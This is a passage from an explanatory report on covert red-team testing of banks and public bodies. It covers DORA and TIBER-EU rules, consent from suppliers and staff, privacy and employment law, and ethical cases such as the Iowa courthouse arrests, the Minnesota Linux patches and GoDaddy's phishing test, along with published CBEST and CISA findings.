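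The supplier of the shared payment software can let testers into its servers, but it may have promised other banks to keep their records confidential, and Veldhaven can't release it from those promises. A safe test would use dummy records and an account that can see only Veldhaven's data. It would reveal little about whether an attacker could get from one bank's data to another's, which may be the most serious danger of sharing a supplier.

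An employee's own phone is harder to include, because asking the employee for permission would reveal the test. The bank may control the work email account on the phone, and perhaps a separately protected work area, but it doesn't control the employee's photographs or private messages. Without entering the phone, the testers could send a text message linking to a false login page and collect the work password the employee types there. Installing a program on the phone would require the employee's permission. If a scenario depends on a compromised phone, the control team can supply one as a leg-up.

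### Pooled tests

Article 26(4) of DORA allows another way to test a shared supplier. If a test for one firm could be expected to harm the service or the confidentiality of data for customers that DORA does not cover, such as hospitals, the firm and the supplier may agree in writing that the supplier will hire external testers itself, for one test covering several financial firms. One designated firm directs the test, which counts for all the firms.

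Under this arrangement, the supplier consents in its own contract with the testers. The participating banks can separately consent to the use of their data. The hospital has not consented, so the testers still need a way to avoid its records.

The European Commission distinguishes pooled tests from joint tests. A joint test covers firms in the same group that share systems or use the same technology provider within the group. A pooled test covers firms that use the same supplier, and their authorities agree which firm to designate after considering the services the supplier provides to each. The designated firm's authority normally leads the test, and the others can observe or assign their own test managers. At least one scenario must include the supplier's systems.

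Pooling saves the individual banks little work. Each control team must still assess its own risks, while the designated firm assesses those that arise from testing together. Unless the lead authority decides otherwise, every bank follows all the steps from preparation to attestation. Pooling also means that more people know about the test, and a leak at one bank could alert defenders at the others. The ECB recommends limiting the number of parties for the sake of coordination, and this should also help keep the test secret.

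### What the contract has to settle

If a contract merely permits an attack on "the bank's network", a tester can't tell from it whether a particular server belongs to the bank or to a supplier. Veldhaven's contract lists the systems and network addresses that the testers may attack, who controls each one, and where that party has given consent. It also sets the dates and the permitted techniques. If the testers find an address that isn't on the list, they must stop and ask.

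Testers who might meet a guard or the police also need a letter of authorisation. It should name people who can confirm the test at any hour and who know exactly what the contract allows.

The ECB also asks that the contract require providers to protect information at least as strictly as the bank does and to notify the bank of any breach. The contract must spell out their duty to destroy data and the actions they may not take, including blackmail. The same requirements apply to a firm's own testers, and the firm should document them in that case. Article 27 of DORA separately requires contracts with external testers to ensure that their handling of the results, from drafting to destruction, creates no risk for the firm.

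The ECB also wants the contract to protect the parties, for example through indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's loss. If Veldhaven listed another company's server by mistake and the testers crashed it, the bank's indemnity could cover the claim against the testers. The testers' indemnity could cover a claim against the bank if they attacked a server that wasn't on the list.

An indemnity is worth little if a small testing company can't afford to pay it. That is one reason to require professional indemnity insurance, which under the Commission's rules must cover misconduct as well as negligence. The bank should still check the policy's limit and exclusions. If the limit is €2 million and an outage costs the bank's customers €5 million, €3 million of the loss is uninsured. An indemnity or insurance policy also can't replace missing consent, since neither binds the prosecutor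 or the owner of the server.

### Staff data and employment law

The ECB tells firms to check whether some activities are legal, such as collecting staff data and passwords or sending people into the firm under false identities. It says the firm's full consent will "mitigate many of the legal concerns". This is true of computer crime law, but an employer can't waive its employees' privacy rights.

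Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the bank needs a legal basis for using personal data. In a compulsory test it could point to its legal obligation under DORA. In a voluntary one it would probably rely on its legitimate interests, which it must weigh against the employees' interests. In either case it may use only the data it needs. If a marketing employee's public post about a trade fair is enough to make a forged email convincing, the bank would find it hard to justify using a post about her child's illness.

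Leaked passwords raise a question of consent as well as privacy. If the intelligence provider finds a password that a bank employee once used for a shopping site, the testers may try it on her work account, because the bank controls that account. Trying it on her private email would mean attacking a system for which the bank cannot give consent.

Under the GDPR, an organisation that obtains personal data from someone other than the person it concerns must normally inform that person within a month. An exception applies where informing them would seriously impair the purpose of using the data, which could justify not telling people during a covert test. This justification weakens once the control team has told the defenders about the test.

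The delegated regulation gives firms little help with these questions. Recital 30 records that the European Data Protection Supervisor, who advises EU institutions on privacy, delivered an opinion on 20 August 2024, but does not describe its content. The articles mention personal data only as one kind of "sensitive information". A test manager can require the testers' and defenders' reports to omit such information, which could keep an employee's name from readers who don't need it.

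Under German employment law, an employer generally also needs the agreement of the works council, an elected body that represents employees, before introducing technical equipment that can monitor their behaviour or performance. Software that records who opened a forged attachment might fall under this rule even if the bank says it is testing its defences rather than its staff, because the records would still show what individuals did.

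Asking the works council just before a test would tell more people about it. The bank could instead negotiate a standing agreement that allows covert tests without giving their dates and bars managers from disciplining anyone over the results. This would address the works council's legal rights, but not the question of whether individual employees have consented in a moral sense.

### When the incident is a test

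Firms under DORA must report major technology incidents to their authority. They must send the first notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. These deadlines seem to conflict with the ECB's instruction that the control team should hold back reports that a real attack would require.

DORA's definition of an incident removes most of the conflict. An incident is an event, or series of linked events, that is "unplanned by the financial entity", compromises its systems and harms its data or services. When Veldhaven's testers log in to the payment server as planned, the defenders have no incident to report, although they don't know this.

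If an approved command unexpectedly takes the payment server down for three hours, however, the bank should assess the outage like any other and report it if it is major, because it planned the command but not the outage. The incident manager may blame a criminal in the first draft of the report, so the control team must make sure that the authority learns the true cause. It could do this through the test manager without telling the defenders.

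Under the GDPR, an organisation must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. Copying a marked dummy file causes no breach, but losing a laptop that holds real customer records may well cause one. The Commission lists "potential breach notification" among the testers' restoration procedures at the end of a test, which would be far too late for a laptop lost in the second week. The contract should therefore require the testers to tell the bank immediately.

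### The arrests at an Iowa courthouse

Two testers went to jail in September 2019 because of a dispute over who could authorise their test. Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn worked for Coalfire, a US security company that Iowa's State Court Administration had hired to test its security. Early on 11 September they set off an alarm in the Dallas County courthouse.

The testers' contract let them impersonate staff and follow employees into buildings, but not force doors open or interfere with alarms, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020). They found a door unlocked, closed it so that it locked, and opened it again with a plastic cutting board. After the alarm sounded, they waited for the police and showed them a letter naming officials who could confirm the job.

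According to *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), six officers checked the two men's identities and authorisation and told them they were free to go. The county sheriff, Chad Leonard, then arrived and said that using a tool on the door breached the contract. He also said the men had tried to turn off the alarm, which Coalfire denied. One official named in the letter didn't answer the phone, and another said he didn't believe the men had permission for physical break-ins. According to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026), Leonard also insisted that he controlled the courthouse and that only he could authorise such work.

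DeMercurio and Wynn spent nearly 24 hours in custody before their release on $100,000 bail. They first faced felony charges of burglary and possessing burglary tools. Prosecutors later reduced these to misdemeanour trespass, and announced on 30 January 2020 that they had dropped the case.

The client and the testers disagreed about what the contract covered. The court administration said it had hired Coalfire to test electronic access to court records and not "forced entry into a building", as the Associated Press (2019) reported that September. DeMercurio and Wynn say the administration authorised physical tests at five sites and specifically asked for covert entry after hours. In October, the Associated Press (2019) reported that a law firm hired by the court to investigate had found the contract ambiguous but had found no deception by either side.

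A clearer contract might not have been enough. The investigators thought that the state courts could manage security in the areas they oversaw, but that it was unclear whether those areas included anything beyond the courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers. The counties provided security for the buildings, and the investigators thought the greatest problem was the failure to consider how the counties would be affected. Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, told KrebsOnSecurity that his company had not understood that the state owned some things and the county others. The state was in a similar position to a bank that consents to an attack on a supplier's server because the server holds the bank's data.

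DeMercurio and Wynn sued the county and Leonard. On 21 January 2026 they agreed to end the lawsuit in return for $600,000, according to their lawyer's statement, Diaz (2026), *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*. The two men say the settlement confirms that their work was authorised. It supports their complaint about how the county treated them, but the payment to end the lawsuit doesn't establish who could authorise entry to the courthouse.

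Secrecy made the dispute harder to avoid. Diaz says the client wanted to keep the test from law enforcement so that the results would be valid. The client could still have told one senior person in the sheriff's office and left the deputies to respond as usual. Leonard might have objected, but the parties could then have argued about the building before anyone entered it. McAndrew said Coalfire would probably insist on informing the police before future tests for public bodies.

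Iowa's chief justice went further, banning testers from breaking into courthouses or entering them outside business hours, and requiring lawyers to review every testing contract. The court administrator now had to approve each contract personally, with input from sheriffs and others.

### Reform in the United Kingdom

Testers who rely in good faith on permission from a client who had no authority to give it could benefit from a legal defence for honest security work. The Computer Misuse Act contains no such general defence, but the UK government promised one for security researchers in December 2025. In February 2026 the opposition proposed a clause requiring a review of whether a defence is needed, as TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026) records. In May's King's Speech, which sets out planned laws, the government announced that it would reform the act through a National Security Bill.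 The CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King's Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act* called for a defence that covers vulnerability research and threat intelligence.

People briefed on the government's plan told The Record that it was much narrower (*UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*). The defence would cover only scanning internet-facing systems, and researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a weakness. They would also have to be British nationals, hold an accreditation that only about 300 people had, and do the work themselves, so it is unclear whether they could use AI agents. The Home Office replied that it was still refining the proposal.

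Such a defence would do little for covert testers. They don't need it on systems whose controllers have consented, and breaking into another company's server by mistake would go far beyond the scanning it protects.

The reform is also unlikely to arrive soon. In July 2026 Paul Foster, head of the National Cyber Crime Unit, told reporters that he expected a different part of the reform in late 2027 or early 2028, according to Poireault. That part would let the authorities restrict what suspected cybercriminals do before a prosecution. If the defence follows the same timetable, a bank that began a CBEST assessment in late 2026 would probably finish the test under the existing law.

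## Whether deceiving the defenders is ethical

A bank's management body consents to a covert test, but the employees it deceives do not. At Veldhaven, an analyst closed an alert at 2 a.m. without knowing that the bank had arranged the attack behind it, and colleagues later examined that decision in the replay. Two marketing employees opened an attachment designed to fool them. Whether this is acceptable depends mainly on what employees could expect from their jobs and on whether the bank could learn the same things without deceiving them.

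### Defenders, other staff and customers

The ECB counts almost everyone at the bank as a defender, but the bank pays security analysts, unlike other employees, to deal with attacks. A test gives analysts the same work as a real intrusion, and they are deceived only about who is attacking and why.

Marketing and help-desk staff are not employed to defend the bank's systems, and testers who target them have to lie to them directly, by email, by phone or in person. These lies often exploit qualities that the bank normally wants, such as a willingness to help a colleague who has lost a password. Staff at an outside supplier may have even less reason to expect a test, because they may not know that the bank runs them.

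Testers rarely need to deceive customers, but customers bear part of the risk. If the payment server fails, their wages may arrive late. The ECB notes that testers may gather public and dark-web data about a firm's customers as part of the intelligence work. The bank can't ask a million customers for permission without announcing the test, so it must rely on safety controls and dummy records to protect them. Customers also have much to gain if the test prevents a theft.

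### Arguments for secrecy

One argument is that analysts accept covert tests when they take the job, much as shop assistants accept that a customer may be a mystery shopper. This is persuasive if the bank has told them that it runs such tests, what testers may do and how managers will use the results, because they can then at least decide whether to work there. Analysts who were not told about the tests have not consented to secret assessment just by agreeing to defend the bank.

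Secrecy is also necessary to measure detection and response. That is a good reason to hide the date and scenarios from the SOC, but it doesn't justify every lie testers might tell. If Veldhaven mainly wants to test the defences around its payment system, the control team can give the testers a laptop at the start, so they don't need to trick anyone in marketing.

The bank would then learn nothing about how its staff handle forged emails, which may be a weakness. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* (2025) reports that the 2025 analysis of CBEST tests found testers could manipulate staff into revealing passwords or token codes. But if a bank already knows that some employees will open a forged attachment, it learns little by deceiving more of them.

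The public benefit is probably the best reason for testing at all. A theft or long outage at a large bank could harm far more people than the test upsets. However, a covert test should be compared with the next-best test, not with no test. Deceiving someone is justified only by what the bank learns that it would not have learned from an announced exercise or a leg-up, and only if the bank then fixes what it finds.

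The bank also cannot assume that employees benefit from being tricked. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Showing a training page to people who fell for a simulated email did not make them more resistant to phishing, and may have made them more susceptible.

Finally, the defenders learn the truth afterwards. In the EU they learn the details of the attack in the replay, but the ECB requires only the "relevant and appropriate" members of the blue team to take part. A marketing employee who opened an attachment may not be among them, and could first hear about the test from a colleague.

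### Stress, blame and lost trust

Most of the evidence on how staff feel comes from phishing exercises. *Cyber Security Behaviour In Organisations* (2020) summarises a 2014 study by Caputo and colleagues, who debriefed employees after a simulated attack. Most felt shocked, surprised or even angry at themselves for not recognising the emails, and many were disappointed in their abilities. Caputo and colleagues warned that reprimanding such employees could damage their trust in the employer and reduce their productivity. The summary doesn't say how long these feelings lasted.

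Testers also have a reason to choose topics that matter to people at the time. In *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), 4.2% of the AI-written emails classed as "timely" took the recipient to the last recorded step, compared with 0.9% of those classed as "common". The gap was smaller for emails written by people, at 2.5% against 1.2%. Timely emails give testers a better chance of getting in, but they also leave more people embarrassed, possibly about something they cared about.

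No published study appears to measure how SOC analysts feel after a covert test. They handle alarming incidents as part of their job, so the attack itself may trouble them less than learning that their managers were watching. They still lose sleep and effort to a false emergency that, unlike a real one, the bank chose to cause.

Blame may be a greater danger for analysts than stress. Removing names from the report does little to protect them in a small team, because everyone knows who was on duty at 2 a.m. If managers blame the analyst for closing an alert that the test triggered, they may also overlook a useful finding, for example that the payment server's alerts look just like routine maintenance.

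Both *Phishing in Organizations* and *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a later study of phishing training at a company, list loss of trust in the employer among the possible harms. Some distrust is useful, since the bank wants staff to question an unexpected email from the personnel department. But if staff stop trusting how the bank reacts to mistakes, that becomes a security problem, because an employee whom managers scolded over a simulated email may keep quiet after opening a real one.

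Employees also have little power to refuse. Someone who needs the job will probably sign a contract that allows covert tests, so the signature is weak evidence of free consent. Some tests can still be acceptable, because employers also audit accounts and review recorded calls without asking each time, but the bank should limit the harm even if everyone has signed. Agreement from a works council, which can negotiate conditions, would be stronger evidence of consent than a clause that each employee accepted alone.

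### How research rules treat deception

Researchers have long deceived people in experiments, and their rules offer a standard for judging covert tests, even where the rules don't legally apply.

The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, adapts the ethics of medical research to research on computers and networks. Its four principles are respect for persons, which normally requires informed consent; beneficence, which means minimising harm and maximising benefit; justice, which concerns who bears the burdens; and respect for law and the public interest. It also asks researchers to consider people whom a study affects but does not target, who at Veldhaven would include the customers.

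Under the American Psychological Association's standard 8.07, psychologists may deceive participants only if the study's expected value justifies it and no effective alternative is feasible, and never if they expect the study to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as is feasible, at the latest when they finish collecting data, and let participants withdraw their data. A covert test can't fully meet that last requirement. If an analyst closed an alert during the test, the bank can leave her name out of the findings but not what happened, because it needs to repair the weakness this revealed.

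The Common Rule governs human-subjects research that US federal agencies conduct or fund. It lets an ethics board waive informed consent if the research meets five conditions. A covert test meets some of these conditions more fully than others.

1. **The research poses no more than minimal risk.** This means roughly the risk of daily life or a routine examination. For an analyst, a false emergency resembles a bad shift, but the possibility of losing a job over the result would go well beyond that. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* argues that its simulated emails did not add to employees' stress, because phishing tests were already well established at the company. That is reasonable for a mild email. Taken further, it would let a company excuse any distress by causing it regularly.
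2. **The researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver.** Measuring how a SOC reacts to an unexpected attack meets this condition. Tricking an employee merely to obtain a first account usually does not, because the control team could supply one.
3. **Any identifiable private information has to be identifiable for the study to work.** Testers need names to forge emails and to log which accounts they took over. Readers of the results seldom do, and the Bank of England tells firms to redact staff names and email addresses before the regulator receives the test report.
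4. **The waiver will not harm people's rights or welfare.** This depends on how managers may use the results, and on whether the bank respects privacy and employment law.
5. **Where appropriate, people receive more information afterwards.** The replay does this for the defenders who attend. For an employee who answered a forged email, it depends on the bank.

A test of a SOC could meet all five conditions if the analysts know that covert tests happen, can't be punished for the results and learn the truth soon afterwards. A phishing attack on other staff could also meet them, but only if the bank has a good reason to test those employees, uses a mild message and explains the attack to them later.

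Another part of the Common Rule, which comes closer to real consent, exempts some brief, harmless experiments from its other requirements if participants agree in advance that the researchers may mislead them. A 12-week attack is too long to qualify, but a bank could still ask new analysts to agree to covert tests without telling them when one will take place.

### When a test becomes research on people

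The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to produce or contribute to generalisable knowledge. A bank that tests its own SOC to repair its defences isn't doing research in this sense. The Bank of England's anonymised reports share lessons with other firms, but they concern firms' defences rather than the behaviour of individuals. Warning a random half of a bank's analysts about an attack and publishing how the two halves' responses differed would clearly be research on people.

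Ordinary security work can also turn into research. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) describes a scenario in which a European university asks its software engineers to send staff simulated phishing emails. After three campaigns, the administration decides that the emails were too simple, so the engineers run a fourth with personalised emails written with a language model. They then publish the results of all four campaigns in a journal, with the administration's permission but apparently without asking the staff.

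Under the US definition of research, whether the campaigns qualify depends largely on whether the engineers designed them to produce generalizable knowledge. A company can therefore avoid an ethics review by calling an exercise security work, even though the staff it deceives receive the same emails and face the same risks either way. If anyone expects to publish the results, the safest course is to ask for a review before the test begins.

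Similar phishing studies have handled consent and oversight differently. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* obtained a waiver of consent. *Phishing in Organizations* had approval from the company's chief information security officer but did not obtain informed consent or debrief participants, although some employees who fell for an email learned at once that it was fake. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* concluded that its exercise needed no further oversight from an ethics board, but a committee of trusted staff reviewed the emails beforehand to reduce their psychological impact.

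### The University of Minnesota and the Linux maintainers

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether someone could slip security flaws into the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that much of the internet runs on. They sent the maintainers who review changes "hypocrite commits", which look like small improvements but introduce a flaw. According to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, the researchers submitted five patches from two accounts with false identities. One was an ordinary fix sent from the wrong account, and another was valid by mistake. The other three contained real bugs, and the maintainers accepted none of them.

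The researchers published their paper in February 2021. Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University* reports that in April, patches from a separate university project, an automated search for bugs, angered Greg Kroah-Hartman. Kroah-Hartman, who oversees the kernel's stable releases, banned contributions from the university, and developers began to review its earlier work. HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum* reports that the university had submitted nearly 400 bug fixes since 2018.

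The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board concluded that the April patches appeared to be in good faith. The researchers apologised and withdrew the paper. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) apologised again for the extra work and called the project "inappropriately designed".

The experiment broke the principle of respect for persons. Neither the maintainers nor anyone with authority over the kernel had consented. A bank's control team can stop an attack that goes wrong, but here only the researchers knew that the patches were dangerous. The researchers said they did not initially seek an ethics review because they had not seen the study as research on people. The university's review board later agreed that it was not. Yet the study depended on whether particular people would notice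 a flaw, so it is hard to treat it as a study of the review process alone.

The deception also harmed honest contributors. In *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, a message to other developers, Machek (2021) pointed out that nobody from the university had deceived them in 2021. Yet as late as 29 April, notices attached to reversed patches still described the university's contributions as submitted in "bad faith". Machek asked whether the developers owed the university an apology too.

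The researchers could have asked one senior maintainer to approve the experiment and block any flawed patch, while the other maintainers reviewed the patches as usual. In *The TAB report on the UMN affair*, the Technical Advisory Board recommended an internal review process for patches and a guide to good practice, to be written with researchers.

### GoDaddy's holiday bonus

GoDaddy, a US company that manages internet domain names, had the authority to test its own staff, but it chose a cruel message. On 14 December 2020 it emailed hundreds of employees that they could not hold the annual party but would each receive a $650 bonus. The email told them to fill in their details by 18 December. According to The Copper Courier, it came from an address at GoDaddy's own domain, so checking the domain would not have exposed the trick.

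About 500 GoDaddy employees responded to a phishing test that offered a fake holiday bonus. Two days later, the company told them that they had failed the test and had to complete security training, Engadget's *GoDaddy phishing 'test' teased employees with a fake holiday bonus* (2020) reports. GoDaddy apologised after the story became public. It said the test had imitated real attacks but acknowledged that it needed to "be more sensitive to our employees", according to CBS News.

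GoDaddy's test broke the principle of beneficence, because the company could have measured how staff handle forged emails without promising them money in a year of economic hardship. Covert tests already leave out many things criminals do, such as bribing staff, so this one could have left out the promise of money too, even though criminals do use such promises and a milder email might have fooled fewer people. The company could have discussed this kind of lure openly in training instead.

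GoDaddy's explanation made matters worse because it told employees they had failed and assigned them mandatory training. They had to take the training after failing one test, whereas the "deterrent group" in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* had to take it only after failing two.

### What the frameworks require of testers

The ECB wants contracts to forbid testers from blackmailing, threatening or bribing employees. It also requires the test plan to set "ethical boundaries for social engineering", meaning attacks that manipulate people, and to explain how the testers will protect privacy. The firm and the testers decide what those boundaries are. GoDaddy's email contained no threat, bribe or blackmail, so a similar one would be allowed unless the test plan prohibited it.

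In the UK, testing companies must belong to CREST, a professional body with enforceable codes of conduct. The Bank of England accepts that firms may have to drop some scenarios for ethical reasons, but doesn't say which. CREST can handle complaints between a firm and its suppliers, but the guide describes no such process for employees upset by the testers.

Both frameworks prioritise learning over grades. The defenders take part in the ECB's feedback meeting at the end, where they can criticise how they were treated during the test. But neither framework prohibits firms from disciplining analysts over the results. The ECB's guidance on choosing a control team covers legal, technical and crisis skills, but not staff welfare or a role for the personnel department.

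*Two Methodologies for Physical Penetration Testing Using Social Engineering* (Dimkov, van Cleeff and colleagues, 2010) describes tests designed to reduce the effect on employees. In one version, the person responsible for the object the testers try to take knows about the test, and the testers deceive only the people nearby. teiss' *A human first guide to red teaming* recommends arranging support and counselling for staff in advance, holding a blame-free debriefing and recognising employees who were vigilant.

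Veldhaven could put more specific limits in its test plan:

- Testers may not use messages about bonuses, dismissals, illness or family emergencies.
- They must end a call or conversation if the person becomes distressed.
- The control team reports results by department, or for the whole bank where a department is small.
- Someone explains the test privately to each employee whom the testers tricked, before colleagues discuss it.
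- Managers may not discipline anyone for being deceived or for missing the attack.

The first two limits make the test less realistic, so the report should mention them. A low response to a dull email about parking permits doesn't show that staff would resist one promising a bonus. The ban on discipline also needs an exception for deliberate misconduct, such as selling passwords. The bank should define that exception before the attack, so managers can't stretch it afterwards to cover an honest mistake.

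## What covert tests have found and how far the findings reach

The fullest regular account of what covert tests find comes from the UK. Every year the financial regulators review recent CBEST assessments and publish the common weaknesses without naming the firms. The latest review, the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), covers 13 assessments, while the 2024 edition doesn't give a number. Most of the weaknesses are basic, and most of those in the 2025 edition also appear in the 2024 one.

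| Area | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and passwords | Passwords in plain text, administrator logins without a second check, shared privileged accounts | Weak passwords, passwords in plain text, administrator and service accounts with too much access |
| Configuration | Unpatched and inconsistently secured systems | The same, and weak encryption of stored data |
| Network | Few internal barriers, poor inspection of traffic | The same |
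| Staff | Employees who gave away passwords or fell for forged emails | The same, and help desks that barely checked who was calling |
| Detection and response | Poorly tuned tools, unnoticed copying of data, failure to contain testers after detecting them | Poorly tuned tools, unnoticed copying of data |

The 2024 edition covers what happened after a detection in more detail. Some firms noticed the testers but couldn't contain them. Some also lacked a separate channel for discussing the incident, so an intruder could have read their plans for the response. Neither problem is on the 2025 list. That might reflect progress, but the two editions probably cover mostly different firms, and the Bank doesn't say how many firms had each weakness.

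The Bank reports a total of 469 successful tactics across 13 assessments in 2025, or about 36 per assessment. It mapped the testers' methods to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. A tactic in that catalogue is a broad aim, such as getting in or stealing passwords, and in 2025 the catalogue had only 14 of them for attacks on company networks. Counting each tactic once per assessment would give at most 182, so the 469 must include repeated uses or narrower techniques. The Bank does not report failed attempts, so the success rate is unknown. It would be 94% if the testers made 500 attempts, but only 9% if they made 5,000.

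The most common scenarios in 2025 were an attack through a supplier, the manipulation of staff and a malicious insider.

### Lessons from TIBER

The published lessons from TIBER tests are mostly about how to run a test. *Lessons Learned and Evolving Practices of the TIBER Framework for Resilience Testing* (Hielkema and Kleijmeer, 2019) describes the early years at the Dutch central bank, where both authors worked. The central bank took part in the 2017 pilot round, in which each firm's intelligence provider began by studying the general threats to the financial sector. The central bank decided to do this once for all the firms, which cut costs and made the simulated attackers more consistent.

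Some people worried that firms would be less willing to undergo a daring test if a finding could trigger immediate supervisory measures. The Dutch central bank therefore kept its TIBER team separate from its supervisors. The supervisors received a summary and the repair plan, and could read more detailed results at the firm's offices. Participation was voluntary. Hielkema and Kleijmeer contrast this with CBEST, which UK authorities ran from their supervisory role, and think the Dutch approach won closer engagement from the industry.

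The Dutch and German central banks also concluded that a test can come too early. *When will my entity learn the most from a TIBER test* (De Nederlandsche Bank and Deutsche Bundesbank, 2023) advises firms to have a base level of security first, so that the test yields a manageable number of findings and the firm can carry out the repairs. Denmark's central bank, which has run tests since January 2019, based a decision about its programme on "good experiences with the tests" (Danmarks Nationalbank, 2021), but it was judging tests that it runs itself.

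Much better evidence probably exists in the authorities' files. The guidance on test summaries in the ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2025) tells firms to record which flags the testers captured and missed, what the defenders detected, which leg-ups the testers used and why each attack succeeded. An official quoted in Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026) said around 80 banking groups had been notified they must undergo a test. In a few years the authorities could have dozens of summaries in a similar format. Without identifying any bank, they could publish figures such as the share of flags testers captured without a leg-up and the typical number of days before the first detection. No such figures appear to be public yet.

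### Five months inside a federal agency

The US cybersecurity agency CISA publishes few reports on its tests, but each describes a case in detail. CISA (2024) describes SILENTSHIELD, a test that ran for eight months in 2023 at a large federal civilian agency. Unlike a bank's testers, CISA has legal authority to look for weaknesses in federal systems with or without an agency's permission. It did not tell the agency's SOC about the test for the first five months.

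The testers got in through a web server with a known flaw that the agency had failed to repair for three months. They promptly told the agency's trusted agents, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the update and didn't investigate the affected servers thoroughly. The testers cracked a weak password from an old backup file and took over the whole part of the network that ran the Solaris operating system, but they couldn't get from there to the agency's Windows machines.

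The testers got in with a forged email. On a shared drive, they found a file of unencrypted passwords that a former employee had left behind. They used it to log in to two powerful accounts whose passwords nobody had changed for over eight years. They then gained full control of the Windows network, and from there they entered a partner organisation's network.

After reaching their main goals, the testers imitated less skilled attackers to see whether anyone would respond. Five months into the test, the agency had not asked CISA whether it was behind any suspicious activity and did not appear to be investigating any. CISA then told the SOC about the test and began working with it openly.

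In its summary, CISA says the testers remained undetected throughout the covert phase. Its own account is more complicated, because people and software at the agency had noticed parts of the attack:

- Security software caught and isolated several of the testers' tools, including the program delivered by the forged email. The SOC's daily routine did not always include reading these alerts.
- The Solaris administrators spent weeks looking into odd behaviour on their machines, but the SOC knew nothing about it. The testers watched the investigation and simply reinstalled their program elsewhere.
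- Staff discussed investigations through accounts on the network that the testers controlled.

The defenders missed other signs too. A fault in one of the testers' programs produced 8 GB of continuous traffic in a single afternoon, and the agency's tools did not classify it as unusual. The defenders didn't monitor one kind of outgoing traffic because they believed their parent organisation was monitoring it. They were also used to catching internal testers who relied on particular methods, and CISA's team used different ones.

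The agency thus had enough evidence to start a serious investigation, but no one put it together. An announced test might have hidden this weakness, because analysts who expected an attack would probably have read the alerts.

The agency later removed more than 30% of its service accounts, which programs use to log in, and rebuilt whole clusters of servers. CISA reports that responses to known techniques became measurably faster. The defenders made these improvements while meeting the testers every week, so it is unclear how much of the progress lasted.

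### Other American tests

In November 2024, CISA published a report on a test requested by a critical infrastructure operator, the one with the leftover web shell. The defenders there did much better, but only after CISA sent an official notice about the web shell, which it considered too dangerous to leave unreported. They then started searching and found much of the testers' activity on the Linux servers. Over several weeks they cut off the testers' access to all but four machines. They also noticed someone using a powerful login key at unusual times.

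The notice was a sensible safety measure, but because of it the report cannot show whether the defenders would have found the testers on their own. The testers and trusted agents eventually had the defenders stop blocking the attack and only report what they saw, so the later stages provide little evidence of how well the defenders could have contained it. The test did reveal a failure by the operator's leaders, who had given the repair a low priority after their security staff reported the vulnerability.

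CISA's report of August 2026 allows a closer comparison, because CISA tested a government organisation and a water utility at the same time. It used nearly identical methods on both, according to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026). *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated* (Starks, 2026) reports that the utility's SOC isolated the first three compromised workstations after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. Because the defenders had caught the testers so early, the utility's trusted agents gave the testers a machine with the access they would otherwise have had. From there the testers reached sensitive business systems and cloud services. The defenders caught them again on a machine close to the systems that control physical equipment, and isolated it.

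At the government organisation, the testers read the SOC's email and saw low- and medium-severity alerts about their own activity arrive. No one responded to these alerts because they were lost among thousands of false alarms, some rated more severe.

The testers gained full control of both organisations' main networks, so counting captured targets would make the two defences look equal. Only the record of detections and leg-ups shows a difference. CISA tested just one water utility and one government body, so the results don't show that water utilities are better defended in general.

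### What the findings can support

One test is enough to prove that a weakness existed, such as the password file at the federal agency that someone could use to take over the network. A single case can also disprove a general claim, such as the claim that mature security guarantees detection. CISA (2023) tested an organisation with mature security whose defenders detected nothing, even when the testers tried to provoke a response.

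This is an advantage over asking firms how secure they are. Danmarks Nationalbank's 2025 survey of Danish financial firms found their resilience generally high, but the firms rated themselves and nobody verified the answers. In the 2025 CBEST round, firms scored themselves above target in every area of threat intelligence, while the testers found gaps in the detection of attacks. Threat intelligence and detection are different skills, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a firm can score well on paper and still detect attacks poorly.

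The published tests are much weaker evidence of how common such failures are. UK regulators choose firms partly for their importance, the EU rules favour testing large firms with fairly mature defences, and CISA usually tests organisations that ask. An organisation might ask because it takes security seriously or because it suspects a problem, which would bias the results in opposite directions. CISA also publishes only some of its tests, perhaps those with the most instructive failures. The recurring weaknesses at large UK firms make it plausible that smaller firms have them too, but CBEST doesn't measure that.

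The findings also do not show how much testing improves security, because there is no comparison group. A firm that the regulator tests after an incident would probably have strengthened its defences anyway. The same weaknesses recur from one CBEST review to the next, but this does not prove that testing is ineffective. If most of the firms are new each year, they may have these weaknesses because nobody had tested them before.

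The first round of DORA tests might allow a rough comparison between banks tested early and similar banks not yet tested. But the authorities don't choose the order at random, and serious attacks may be too rare to reveal a difference.

Leg-ups make the outcomes harder to compare. If testers capture a flag at ten banks, but at six of them they started from an account the control team gave them, only four results are evidence of a complete route from the internet. The CBEST reviews do not separate successes that involved a leg-up from those that did not.

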